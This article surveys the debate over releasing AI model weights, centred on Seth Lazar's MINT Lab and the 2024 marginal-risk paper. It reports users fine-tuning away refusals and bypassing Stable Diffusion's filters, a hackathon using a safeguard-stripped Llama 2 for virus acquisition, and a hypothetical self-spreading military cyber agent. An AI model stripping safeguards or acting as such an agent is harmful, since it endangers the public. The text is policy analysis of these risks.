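# Seth Lazar's MINT Lab and the debate over open-weight AI models

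## The lab and the dispute over releasing model weights, 2019 to early 2024

Since 2019, researchers, companies and governments have debated whether developers of capable AI models should publish the models' weights, and whether doing so does more good than harm. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does, so anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it and alter it. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who founded the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab at the Australian National University (ANU), joined the debate in February 2024, when he and 24 co-authors released a position paper. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) examines how releasing weights affects society and how much risk it adds to what already exists.

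Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. Kapoor and colleagues call such a model open if its weights are widely available and closed otherwise. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a website or a programming interface, where the developer can watch for misuse and block offenders. Much of the argument is about fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch, and someone with a copy of the weights can do it without asking anyone.

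"Open-weight" is a weaker condition than "open source", though people often use the terms interchangeably. Under the 2024 definition, a developer only has to make the weights widely available. It may keep the training data and code private, and its licence may forbid certain uses, such as building a competing model. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that allows any use. When the paper appeared, the Open Source Initiative, which decides which software licences count as open source, was still working out what the term should mean for AI. The difference matters to scientists because weights alone are little help for finding out whether a model took a bias from its data, or whether test questions had leaked into the training set.

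Lazar worked on the ethics of war and risk before turning to AI. His lab opened on 26 April 2022 with a public lecture by the author Jamie Susskind (ANU School of Philosophy, *Jamie Susskind Lecture*, 2022). It works on the philosophy of computing and AI safety, and most of its members are philosophers, with some computer scientists and lawyers. One current project tests whether language models can recognise moral reasons and act on them, and another is about what rules should apply to AI agents.

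The lab has since moved to the School of Government and Policy at Johns Hopkins University, in Washington. Its news log dates the move to January 2025, which is too early. When Pearson (2026), in *Thursday Seminar, June 11th*, invited ANU's philosophers to a talk by Lazar, a colleague added that it would also be a farewell. Later that month, Leiter Reports' *Lazar from ANU to Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy* (2026) reported that Lazar would start the new post that autumn. The 2024 paper therefore dates from his time at ANU.

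### From GPT-2 to the executive order

OpenAI started the dispute in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could continue a prompt with whole paragraphs of coherent prose. AI researchers had a strong habit of publishing their work openly, but OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It published a much smaller version instead, and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It also conceded that some outside researchers could reproduce the model, but expected that withholding the weights would limit who did so at first and allow time for discussion.

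Some people thought the alarm was overdone and pointed out that Photoshop had let anyone fake a picture for years. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, replying that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. A post on the fast.ai site, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), presented the case for release because few people had yet argued it carefully, but did not claim to settle the matter. The disagreement over Photoshop was about how much a new tool adds to what people can do without it, which Lazar and his co-authors would make their central question five years later.

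In May 2019 OpenAI switched to what it called staged release. It published a medium-sized GPT-2 that month, a larger one in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, several outside researchers had reproduced the work in whole or in part, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI published its findings alongside the full model. In a Cornell University survey, readers had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the larger model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce extremist propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The lack of strong evidence is itself weak support for either side of the dispute. GPT-2 may not have been capable enough to be worth misusing,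 and OpenAI itself expected abuse to become more likely as such models grew more reliable.

The release of Stable Diffusion's weights led to clear harm. Stability AI released the model, which generates images from written descriptions, in August 2022, and Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) noted that it would run on most recent consumer hardware. Stability AI had built in filters against sexual images, but users easily bypassed them because they had the weights. Pornography made with offshoots of the model spread across the internet, some of it resembling real people who had not consented. Stability AI (2023) defended its policy in a May 2023 statement to a US House subcommittee, saying that it released models openly to promote access for all, so that developers could freely adapt them, and that an ethical use licence governed Stable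 Diffusion. But a developer has few means of enforcing a licence on copies that run on other people's computers.

In early 2023 Meta tried to limit access to the weights of its LLaMA language models, offering them only to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. The weights quickly leaked. US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about how the company had handled the release. In July Meta deliberately published the weights of the successor, Llama 2.

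A US executive order of 30 October 2023 required the Department of Commerce to report to the president on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. In the European Union, negotiators partly exempted open models from the AI Act's obligations, and Britain's new AI Safety Institute named widely available weights as one of its priorities. In February 2024 an agency of the Department of Commerce asked the public for comments. The paper Lazar co-signed is dated 27 February, and its definition of an open model follows the wording of the executive order.

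### The case for restriction in 2023

The most developed argument against release came in a long report from a group centred on the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that openness had so far done far more good than harm for most software and most AI, and that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers. They worried about "highly capable" models, meaning those that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. They expected that some of these, in the near future, might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They argued that the developer of such a model should not release its weights, at least not initially.

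Seger and colleagues thought that openness, which had served software security well, would not do the same for AI models. When outsiders find a hole in open-source software, the maintainers can usually patch it, and honest users have good reason to install the patch. Finding out why a model does something dangerous takes a great deal of time and money, and the remedy is often unclear. Developers who do produce a safer version cannot make anyone adopt it, and malicious users have good reason to keep the old one. Malicious users can also strip out the safeguards or fine-tune the model to give it new harmful abilities. For these reasons, Seger and colleagues expected the offence-defence balance (whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more) to shift towards attackers as models improved. They also wrote that "there is no 'undo' function" for published weights, so a mistaken release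 would be permanent.

They added that developers could achieve much of what people want from openness in other ways, such as giving researchers and auditors special access, releasing models in stages, or letting the public take part in decisions about AI, though they granted that each has shortcomings. Where the stakes were high enough, they wanted governments to step in with liability law, licensing or fines. The argument is coherent, but it depends on a forecast that models soon to come would give attackers much more than they could get elsewhere.

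*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) tried to support that forecast with evidence on biological weapons. It reports a hackathon in which participants played attackers trying to obtain a pandemic virus. They put openly malicious requests to two versions of Llama 2, the ordinary one and one tuned to drop its refusals. The team concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire such agents, however well the developer had safeguarded them. This comparison mainly tests the safeguards and how much a model reveals without them. Lazar's co-authors would object that it does not measure how much the unguarded model adds to an ordinary web search.

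### The 2024 paper and its authors

Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University led the paper. Lazar is listed alphabetically among the co-authors, so the position of his name doesn't indicate how much he wrote. MINT Lab's page on the work, *On the Marginal Risk of Open Foundation Models*, credits the two leaders and summarises the argument without adding a position of the lab's own. The lab does, however, list Kapoor as an affiliate, and in December 2023 Lazar had published an essay with Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, another of the paper's 25 authors, titled "Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones".

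Several of the authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness. Joelle Pineau was at Meta, Yacine Jernite at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, Peter Cihon at GitHub and Victor Storchan at Mozilla AI. Two more came from EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models, and one from the Open Source Initiative. Most of the others were academics. A note on the first page says the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of their employers. However, Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy's *Seth Lazar* lists Google and OpenAI, which both sell access to closed models, among the funders of Lazar's research. A sceptical reader might still discount the paper's optimism about openness a little. Its account of how open models differ from closed ones is easier to check, because nearly all of it follows from somebody other than the developer having a copy.

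### Five properties of open-weight models

Kapoor and colleagues identify five such differences: broader access, greater customizability, local use, no way to withdraw a release, and weak monitoring. They attribute both the benefits and the risks of openness to these differences.

Broader access lets people the developer never vetted work with the model. Academics, auditors and journalists can examine it and find faults the developer missed, but a fraudster can also get hold of it. A developer may restrict who can download the weights, though the LLaMA leak showed that such restrictions can do little to stop them from spreading. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware and some expertise, so not everyone who has the weights can use them.

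People who have a model's weights can change it in ways that closed services rarely allow. They can fine-tune it, or shrink it to run on a smaller machine by storing each weight less precisely or removing parts of the network. One team had used this freedom to build models for the Thai language, and others use it to train away a model's refusals. Fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of closed models too, as researchers had found, and by January 2024 OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5. But the developer of a closed model chooses which changes to permit, while anyone with a copy of open weights can make that choice themselves, which is also why the authors connect customizability with the distribution of power.

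Local use is most valuable when data are sensitive. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers and adapt it to confidential records that it cannot legally send to an outside company, or does not want to. Running a model locally gives the same privacy to people who use it for scams.

Developers cannot undo the release of a model's weights. They can ask hosting sites to stop distributing the weights, but people who have already downloaded them can keep and share their copies. Kapoor and colleagues agree with Seger's group on this and state explicitly that release is irreversible, but they also see a benefit for research. Companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment that relied on one, whereas a scientist who has a model's weights can repeat the experiment for as long as the file survives.

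Monitoring is weak partly because developers can't see how their models are used on private computers. But some companies specialise in hosting open models and know which ones their customers use, so a developer could arrange with them for some oversight. Developers of closed models can cut off an abuser, though the authors qualify this with "in theory". Closed models' filters also interfere with legitimate work. One research team simulating online communities needed a model that would write toxic comments, as real people do, and most closed models would have suppressed them.

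## February 2024: a framework for judging the added risk of misuse

Each of these five properties helps both people who misuse a model and people who use it well, so the properties alone are not enough to judge whether a particular release is dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues propose estimating the release's marginal risk, which is how much releasing the model's weights adds to the risk of deliberate misuse, beyond what people can already do with closed models or older technology such as web search.

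"Marginal" means additional here, as in economics, but some readers took it to mean small. On AI Snake Oil, a newsletter Kapoor wrote with Narayanan, one reader objected that a company that had lost $25 million to a deepfake of its finance chief would not call the risk low. The authors replied that they had not called it low either, and had proposed the framework because somebody needs to assess the risk.

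Total risk is a poor guide to whether a developer should publish weights, because much of the harm would happen anyway. Criminals sent fraudulent emails long before language models existed, and they would keep sending them if no company released another model. To know what a restriction would achieve, a government has to subtract that harm first and look at the risk that remains. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, December 2023) had already called this marginal risk the "critical question" and judged the evidence about it "quite limited". Nine of that brief's ten authors later signed the February paper.

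The answer depends on the baseline, which is what the analyst compares the release with. If an open-weight model explains how to do something harmful, it may add a lot of risk compared with a closed model that refuses to explain, but none compared with a web search that finds the same explanation just as quickly. Kapoor and colleagues let analysts compare a release with the world as it is, a closed model, or even a hypothetical alternative, as long as they say which.

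### The six steps

The framework adapts threat modelling, a practice from computer security in which analysts work out who might attack a system, by what route and against what defences.

An analyst begins with threat identification, which means naming one misuse vector (a specific way of doing harm with a model), describing how an attacker would carry it out, and saying who the attacker is and what resources they have. "Cybersecurity" is too broad to be a vector because writing malicious software and finding flaws in other people's software need separate analyses. A lone hacker also works differently from a state agency, and a model that helps the hacker may give the agency no new capability.

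In the next two steps, the analyst describes the world without open-weight models. The first is to work out the existing risk, meaning how much harm of this kind people already suffer. The second is to identify the existing defences and assess how well they work. Some are technical, like spam filters, and others are legal, like the laws against distributing child sexual abuse material.

The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk. An open-weight model may merely duplicate a risk, for example by reciting biology that anyone can read on Wikipedia. It may cause a problem that existing defences handle, since an email filter can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. Or it may make something new possible, or multiply harmful material until the people who deal with it cannot keep up. If the baseline is a closed model, the analyst must also examine that model's safeguards,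 because users can get round them.

The fifth step, ease of defending against new risks, covers how people could respond. Skipping it would mean assuming that attackers gain new tools while defenses stay the same. Defenders may strengthen existing protections or build new ones, and open-weight models may help, for instance by detecting disinformation.

Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions behind the assessment, such as how fast models will improve, how cheap they will be to run and how quickly attackers will adapt. Analysts who agree about what has happened so far may still disagree about these.

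The six steps follow the harm from the model to the victim, and working through them may show that the best place to stop it is somewhere other than the model's release. For example, an email provider can block a phishing message even if nobody can control the model that wrote it.

### Automated search for software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two examples and called the analyses preliminary. One was automated vulnerability detection, in which attackers use tools to search software for flaws they can exploit. The attackers might be individual hackers, small groups or states.

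The existing risk was substantial. Defenders have to worry about every usable flaw because an attacker needs only one. Well-resourced attackers had long used automated tools, including "fuzzers", which find faults by feeding a program large amounts of unexpected input, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing whether a system can withstand a break-in. Organisations already protect their systems in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything. They can also run the same tools and patch what they find, and some pay outsiders who report flaws.

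On marginal risk, the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with open-weight models. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools that supposedly did so, but it was unclear whether open-weight models powered them. The authors also showed ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open-weight one, a piece of code containing a recently discovered flaw and asked each what was wrong with it. Both identified a buffer overflow, in which a program copies more data into a space than it can hold. A programmer checking their own work would ask the same question, so a closed model's developer can see such requests but can't easily tell which come from attackers. This limits the value of monitoring users.

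Defending against cyberattacks looked fairly easy. Google had used language models to extend its fuzzing tool, OSS-Fuzz, and to explain what suspicious files do. The paper also argued that automation favours defenders, because they have better access to their own systems and can watch them for signs of attack.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. Under "uncertainty and assumptions", they said this depended on defenders continuing to have better access to the best tools and investing in their use, and on the offence-defence balance not changing dramatically as models improved. These are large assumptions. The rest of the evidence is mainly an absence of known attacks and a test on one short piece of code, which does little to show whether a model could search a large program unaided. Models improved greatly over the next two years, so the 2024 judgement does not automatically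 apply in 2026.

The example also does not answer Seger and colleagues, whose discussion of cyberattacks focused on creating malware. Kapoor and colleagues say that malware requires a separate analysis, which they did not carry out.

### Intimate images made without consent

The other example was digitally altered sexual images of real people, made without their consent. The makers are typically individuals, or groups that organise on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, and their victims include acquaintances as well as public figures.

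This harm also existed before open-weight foundation models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and face-swapping software later made it easier. By 2020 a bot on Telegram had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Some perpetrators used altered images for extortion. Existing defences did little to stop people making the images, because the software was widespread and ran on ordinary computers. Platforms could do more to limit distribution, and the non-profit StopNCII coordinated the removal of known images across several of them.

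Even against that baseline, the authors found considerable marginal risk. Over the previous two years, people had used open-weight models to make vast numbers of these images. A user can fine-tune such a model to depict a particular person and share it, and others can then produce images of that person with far less skill than Photoshop requires. Closed image models can also keep their restrictions, whereas users can easily bypass Stable Diffusion's filters. The authors could also cite real incidents with identifiable victims, which they could not do for automated vulnerability detection.

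They saw no easy defence. Some of the models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so preventing their spread is generally not feasible. They did think it "feasible and warranted" to crack down on the distribution of models tailored for this purpose, and of the images themselves. Legislators had proposed penalties, but people can share images through anonymous or encrypted channels, and nobody yet knew how well such laws would work. Even if developers find robust safeguards for future models, people will go on misusing those already released.

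That last point limits what restricting releases could now achieve. The first capable open-weight image models added a great deal of risk compared with Photoshop, but the next one might add rather little compared with those models.

In both examples, people already had tools for doing the harm, so the existence of an older tool does not by itself make marginal risk low. The marginal risk differs between them largely because of who benefits from the new tool. A company can use a model to find and fix flaws in its own software before anyone attacks it, but a woman whose face appears in a fake image is not protected by having the model that made it.

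### Seven earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues also used the framework to assess earlier research. They identified seven misuse vectors that people had linked to open-weight models, chose one study of each, and rated how fully it addressed each step. Besides the studies by Seger's and Gopal's teams, they assessed Hazell (2023) on spear phishing (fraud by emails tailored to the recipient); Musser (2023) on disinformation; Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) on scams that use cloned voices; Lakatos (2023) on altered intimate images; and Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) on computer-generated child sexual abuse material.

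| Study | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazell | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | None |
| Seger and colleagues | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Musser | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | Full |
| Gopal and colleagues | Full | None | Partial | None | None | None |
| Ovadya and Whittlestone | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
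| Lakatos | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Thiel and colleagues | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Six of the seven studies clearly identified the threat they examined, but only Thiel and colleagues fully addressed marginal risk, and four offered no evidence of it. Musser, for instance, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. But Kapoor and colleagues thought that running fake accounts and evading moderators probably costs propagandists much more than writing does, so cheaper text may not lead to much more propaganda.

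The rating for spear phishing puzzled one reader of AI Snake Oil, since Hazell had shown that language models can help produce such emails on a large scale. Kapoor replied that Hazell had not shown that the emails would get past spam filters, or that open-weight models were worse in this respect than closed ones. A co-author added that the text of a phishing email can be innocent, because the danger is in a link or attachment that the model never receives. The reader reasonably objected that a company running a closed service knows who has logged in and everything they have asked for, and can compare them with other users. Neither side had measured how many phishing campaigns a closed service would catch, so the comparison with closed models remained unsettled.

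Thiel and colleagues earned full marks partly because they measured a baseline, finding that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they studied. They traced most of the computer-generated material to the Stable Diffusion family of models and described how users had disabled its watermarks. They also explained how realistic fakes make it harder for moderators and police to find real children who need help, and examined the weaknesses of the possible defences. Full marks mean that the analysis is complete, but they don't measure how large the harm is compared with other vectors.

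#### The biosecurity study

Gopal and colleagues received full marks for describing the threat, that untrained people might obtain and release a pandemic virus, and little credit for anything else. The 17 participants in their hackathon ranged from complete novices in biology to graduate students. They had one to three hours with the two versions of Llama 2 and could search the web for papers. None obtained all the information needed, although one came very close. All but one reported that the version without safeguards was much more helpful.

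Every participant had both the model and web search, so the results can't separate the help each gave. No group used a closed model for comparison, either. Gopal and colleagues wrote that people with the right skills could find enough in published sources to map out several routes to the virus. The model might still have made the search quicker or easier for a novice, which would be a marginal risk, but the experiment couldn't measure that.

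Two studies published in January 2024, by the RAND Corporation and OpenAI, did compare people who had access to a language model with people who had only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues report that neither study found the model significantly improved people's ability to find the relevant information. They also suggest that information might not be the main obstacle for an attacker, in which case controls on laboratory materials and equipment could matter more than controls on models. The two studies weaken the case that the models of the time were dangerous in this way, but they do much less to refute Gopal's team, who warned about more capable future models.

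#### What "incomplete" means

When Kapoor and colleagues call a study's analysis incomplete, they mean that the study alone does not show that open-weight models have increased the risk to society. They stress that the analysis need not be flawed. Lakatos, for example, found that sites offering intimate images had tens of millions of visitors, and linked the growth of these services to open-weight models. The study received only partial marks for marginal risk because it did not compare these models with closed models or Photoshop. When Kapoor and colleagues made the comparison themselves, they found that the marginal risk was considerable.

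The review is also small. The authors picked one study for each vector and rated it themselves. They did not require studies to compare open-weight models with anything else, so some of the gaps concern questions the researchers had not set out to answer. The ratings are good evidence that these seven studies leave the size of the marginal risk mostly unknown, but weaker evidence about the research as a whole.

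### Limits of the framework

The paper says that its framework is not enough for deciding whether to release a model. The framework has no method for weighing marginal risk against the benefits of openness, and it leaves out the downsides of withholding a model. A developer could complete all six steps, find a moderate marginal risk and still not know whether to release the model.

The framework also applies only to dangers that somebody has already thought of, since an analyst has to name a threat before assessing it. Coordination is another difficulty. To reduce the number of non-consensual images, model developers would have to work with social media companies and with sites such as Civitai, where people share customised image models. An analyst can recommend this cooperation but cannot enforce it.

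In a footnote, the paper sets aside the possibility that AI systems might take over from humans, calling such scenarios speculative. Its definition of marginal risk covers only intentional misuse in any case. The paper therefore doesn't address the argument against open weights that people could not recall a model that had escaped human control.

Kapoor and colleagues also warned that low marginal risk now does not prove that risks will not arise later, as models and defences change. They presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. The abstract of that version, *Position* by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), reports the same findings in the same words, with two edits that do not change the substance of the argument. It names Llama 3 instead of Llama 2 as an example of an open model, and it describes the five properties as "mediating" benefits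 and risks, where the preprint said they lead to both.

### Recommendations on research and liability

Because the evidence was so thin, the authors mainly asked for better research. They wanted researchers to describe the present situation carefully, assume realistic attackers, and consider every stage between a model's release and the eventual harm. They also wanted anyone studying a speculative threat to explain why the results would apply more widely. They thought governments should fund this work and keep it independent of the companies that develop the models. If it showed serious marginal risks, governments could then consider further measures, such as strengthening the systems that attackers target.

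They also asked developers of open-weight models to state which safety measures they had taken and which they were leaving to the businesses that build on their models. Otherwise, each side may assume the other has dealt with a problem.

Kapoor and colleagues defended openness more strongly on liability. Two US senators, Blumenthal and Hawley, had proposed making AI companies liable for harm, and several governments were considering requirements to watermark AI-generated content. Kapoor and colleagues argued that developers of open-weight models would struggle to comply if such rules held them responsible regardless of how others had altered or used a model, because they can do little to monitor or prevent that use. Bommasani and colleagues had made the same point in their brief, that a rule that applies equally to all developers may place a much heavier burden on those whose users can modify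 the model to produce illegal content. Kapoor and colleagues wanted governments to impose such heavy burdens only if they could sufficiently justify the damage to open development.

Gopal and colleagues had recommended nearly the opposite. They proposed making developers liable for all misuse that results from the spread of a model's weights, once the damage passes a set threshold. A developer who cannot control a model after release could limit that liability only by insuring against it or by not releasing the model. Gopal's team intended the rule to discourage dangerous releases. Kapoor and colleagues are right that such a rule would burden open developers more than closed ones. Whether that burden is unfair depends on how much harm open releases add, and nobody had yet measured this for most of the seven misuse vectors.

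## Open weights and the concentration of power, 2023 to 2026

The marginal-risk framework leaves out some benefits of openness. One of them, spreading power over AI more widely, is close to Lazar's own research. His 2023 Tanner Lectures on AI and Human Values at Stanford University were about the power people gain over others by running the software that connects them. He revised the first lecture as *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), and the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published it in January 2025.

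### How developers come to govern their users

People now meet, trade and argue through social media, search engines, online shops and chatbots. Lazar calls the network of relationships that run through such systems the Algorithmic City. A law forbids an act and threatens a penalty, but people can still break it, whereas whoever designs a computational system can make the act impossible. Meta did this in its virtual world, Horizons, by giving avatars a personal boundary so that other users could not grope them.

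Lazar uses "govern" to mean deciding on the norms that make up an institution or community, putting them into practice and enforcing them where necessary. Companies that run these systems do all three, often for billions of people. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power* quotes Lazar as saying "never before have so many people been subject to so much private authority."

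AI developers govern in the same way. Lazar thinks the real target of alignment, the training that makes a model behave acceptably, is the user, although developers usually describe it as a means of controlling the model. When a developer trains a chatbot not to explain how to build a bomb, it takes that option away from the user. Developers also leave some cases to the model. Anthropic trained its Claude models on a list of principles that overlapped and sometimes conflicted, and left the model to work out how they applied.

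Lazar doesn't want to abolish this power, because somebody has to stop users from preying on one another. He asks what ends it serves, how its holders use it, and who has the right to hold it. Good ends are not enough if the people subject to the power cannot see the rules, challenge decisions or resist. Even holders who follow good procedures need authority, which must come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures. Facebook's Oversight Board often reaches reasonable decisions by careful procedures, but in Lazar's view it has no authority to govern, because the company created it unilaterally. A company that has aligned its model with "human values" has at best shown that it uses its power for good ends.

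In a commentary on the lecture, the philosopher Jorgensen agreed that theories about state coercion fit these systems poorly but questioned Lazar's decision to start from those who govern. This objection matters for open weights because publishing a model can change who governs without changing how they treat the people they govern.

### The 2024 paper's claims about power

Kapoor and colleagues cite Lazar's lecture in support of the first benefit of open-weight models they discuss, which concerns who decides what a model may do. They argue that models, like social media, increasingly mediate people's access to information and their interactions with one another. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do, whereas people who build on an open-weight model can change how it behaves.

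This would spread power among more people, though it would not meet Lazar's standard for legitimate power. A bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model sets the rules for its customers, who may have no more say than they had under the original developer. Customers could move to another bank, but Lazar argues that freedom to leave doesn't give a ruler authority, because a choice between bad regimes justifies neither of them and equals don't treat each other on "take it or leave it" terms. He also warns that easy exit can get in the way of good governance, which needs some central authority. Elsewhere in the lecture, he says that leading AI companies are right to build safeguards into their models, and contrasts them with open-source developers who have put all responsibility on users. Together, the two works support open weights as a check on a few companies' control, but not as a license for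 anyone with a copy to do as they like with it.

The paper also discusses monoculture, in which many products depend on the same model. A single fault can then affect all of them, as happened with Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws in widely used processors. Researchers have also suggested that relying on a few models could make culture more uniform. Kapoor and colleagues think open weights may help because developers can customise them more and make their products behave less alike. But if most developers start from the same popular open-weight model and change little, their products will probably share its faults.

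Their argument about competition starts with the cost of training. Meta used 3.3 million hours of processor time to train the Llama 2 models. At the February 2024 cloud price of $1.80 an hour, the computing alone would have cost about $6 million. A small company that downloads the weights avoids this expense and can compete in selling products built on such models. It still needs computers to run the model, and the authors concede that open weights are unlikely to reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing.

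Developers of open-weight models generally lack the user feedback that helps closed developers improve their models. Customisation also splits users among many versions, which weakens economies of scale.

Kapoor and colleagues admitted that the economic benefits of openness were "largely undocumented". If customers choose models mainly for their quality, openness may do little to widen choice or cut costs. They therefore asked competition regulators to measure the benefits of foundation models and how much openness contributes to them, and noted that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had started to do so. Their argument that openness spreads power had a gap in evidence similar to the one they found in studies of misuse.

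### AI agents and the lab's later work

Lazar took a firmer position on open weights once AI agents began to appear. An agent can do tasks such as booking a trip or buying groceries with little supervision, and its user may come to rely on it for nearly everything they do online. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect agents to be "platform agents" by default, serving the companies that already dominate search, shopping and social media, or newer ones that hope to replace them. Such an agent would know its user "like a close friend" and could use that knowledge to steer them towards products that earn the company money. Switching would be hard because a new agent would lack what the old one had learned over the years.

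The authors prefer "agent advocates", agents that users control and that act only for them. An advocate could gather posts from several social networks into one feed, or run a group chat across rival messaging services. People could then leave a platform without losing touch with the others on it.

The paper calls open-weight models "likely essential" for this. A small company could build an advocate on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would be exposed if the supplier changed its strategy, and its users would have no real guarantee that the agent acted only for them. If the user or a trusted company holds the weights, the original developer can't quietly replace the model. Having the weights doesn't prove the model will act in the user's interest, though, and the authors accept that nobody has worked out how to make agents reliably serve their users.

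They also doubted that the supply of such models was secure. In 2025 the leading open-weight developers included Meta, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They expected Meta and Google to use their licences to forbid agents that drew revenue away from the companies' platforms. Chinese developers had to follow rules set by the Communist Party. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar therefore urged democratic governments to build public AI models. They also urged them to make computing power affordable, because for some time a good advocate would probably need more of it than a personal device could provide.

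They also wanted regulators to stop platforms from blocking outside agents. Agents would carry credentials linking them to someone accountable, and clearinghouses would check their transactions for fraud and collusion. Open weights are one part of this larger programme, most of which governments and standards bodies would have to build.

The authors' answer on misuse is less convincing. They acknowledge that agent advocates "may even embolden malicious actors", but argue that, with suitable safeguards and governance, advocates would be a Pareto improvement on the default path, meaning that some people would gain and nobody would lose. But someone defrauded by an agent whose owner had removed its safeguards would lose. The claim holds only if the safeguards prevent such cases, and much of the infrastructure the authors describe did not yet exist.

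In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) suggest that agents could help citizens understand complex issues, spot manipulation and organise against overreach by companies or governments, provided democratic states give enough support to "open and decentralized access to frontier models". That phrase doesn't settle whether developers should publish weights, since a public body could give many people access to a model without letting them copy it. Lazar and Cuéllar also warn that citizens cannot hand core democratic functions, such as making final decisions, to agents without losing what makes those functions worthwhile. MINT Lab's research questions include what institutions a "safe, decentralised AI agent economy" would need, which also doesn't settle whether developers should publish weights.

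In *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues worked with Lazar towards a compound measure of how much power different groups have to shape AI. They wrote that nobody yet had an aggregate index for tracking shifts in that power. Such an index could help test the 2024 paper's claims, for instance by showing whether small developers gained influence after a major open release, although it would be hard to separate the effect of the release from other changes.

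### Military cyber agents

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) are much more cautious about publishing weights. Timothy Dubber, a doctoral student at the lab, led the work under Lazar's supervision. He and Lazar argue that states will build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction, and that losing control of one could be catastrophic.

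Dubber and Lazar divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from studying the target to doing the damage, and argue that specialised AI tools could already handle all but the last with little or no help. In their example, a state tells an agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent breaks into the electoral commission's network and finds in stolen documents that staff print the voter rolls a week before the vote. It wipes the servers and backups the day before printing, so the rolls can't be printed.

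Such an attack would be serious but limited. The authors fear an agent that spreads copies or parts of itself across networks worldwide, because defenders could never be sure they had removed them all. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and they admit that running a large model across scattered computers would be slow and difficult. Most of their evidence comes from separate tools that each perform one stage, so it shows that the danger is plausible but not how soon a complete system would work.

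Several of their countermeasures are compatible with open release. Operators of power and water systems can divide their networks into separate parts and keep manual controls and paper records. These precautions help no matter who holds the model an attacker uses.

It is harder to limit the spread of the agents themselves while keeping model weights open. Dubber and Lazar warn that someone could rebuild such an agent from model weights alone. They want researchers to weigh risks against benefits before releasing the weights of models that could support autonomous cyberattacks, particularly models that can find software flaws or carry out a whole intrusion unaided. They say restricted or staged publication may sometimes be better. They don't propose a general ban on open weights, and they reject an international ban on the agents because rogue states and criminals would ignore it.

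In 2025 this exception could look narrow, since few models had such abilities. But general-purpose models have since become much better at finding software flaws, and an agent advocate also needs a model that can plan and act online by itself. Weights capable enough to free users from platforms may therefore be increasingly useful to attackers. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar make their support for advocates subject to "appropriate safety standards", and Dubber and Lazar ask for a "structured risk-benefit analysis". A developer applying either would still have to decide how much added danger to accept for the sake of users' independence.

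### Does openness spread power?

Some critics doubt that openness spreads power at all. David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued in 2023 that it can entrench large firms. A start-up with a free model may still have to rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The firm that publishes the model also writes the licence and can keep its next model closed once openness stops being useful to it.

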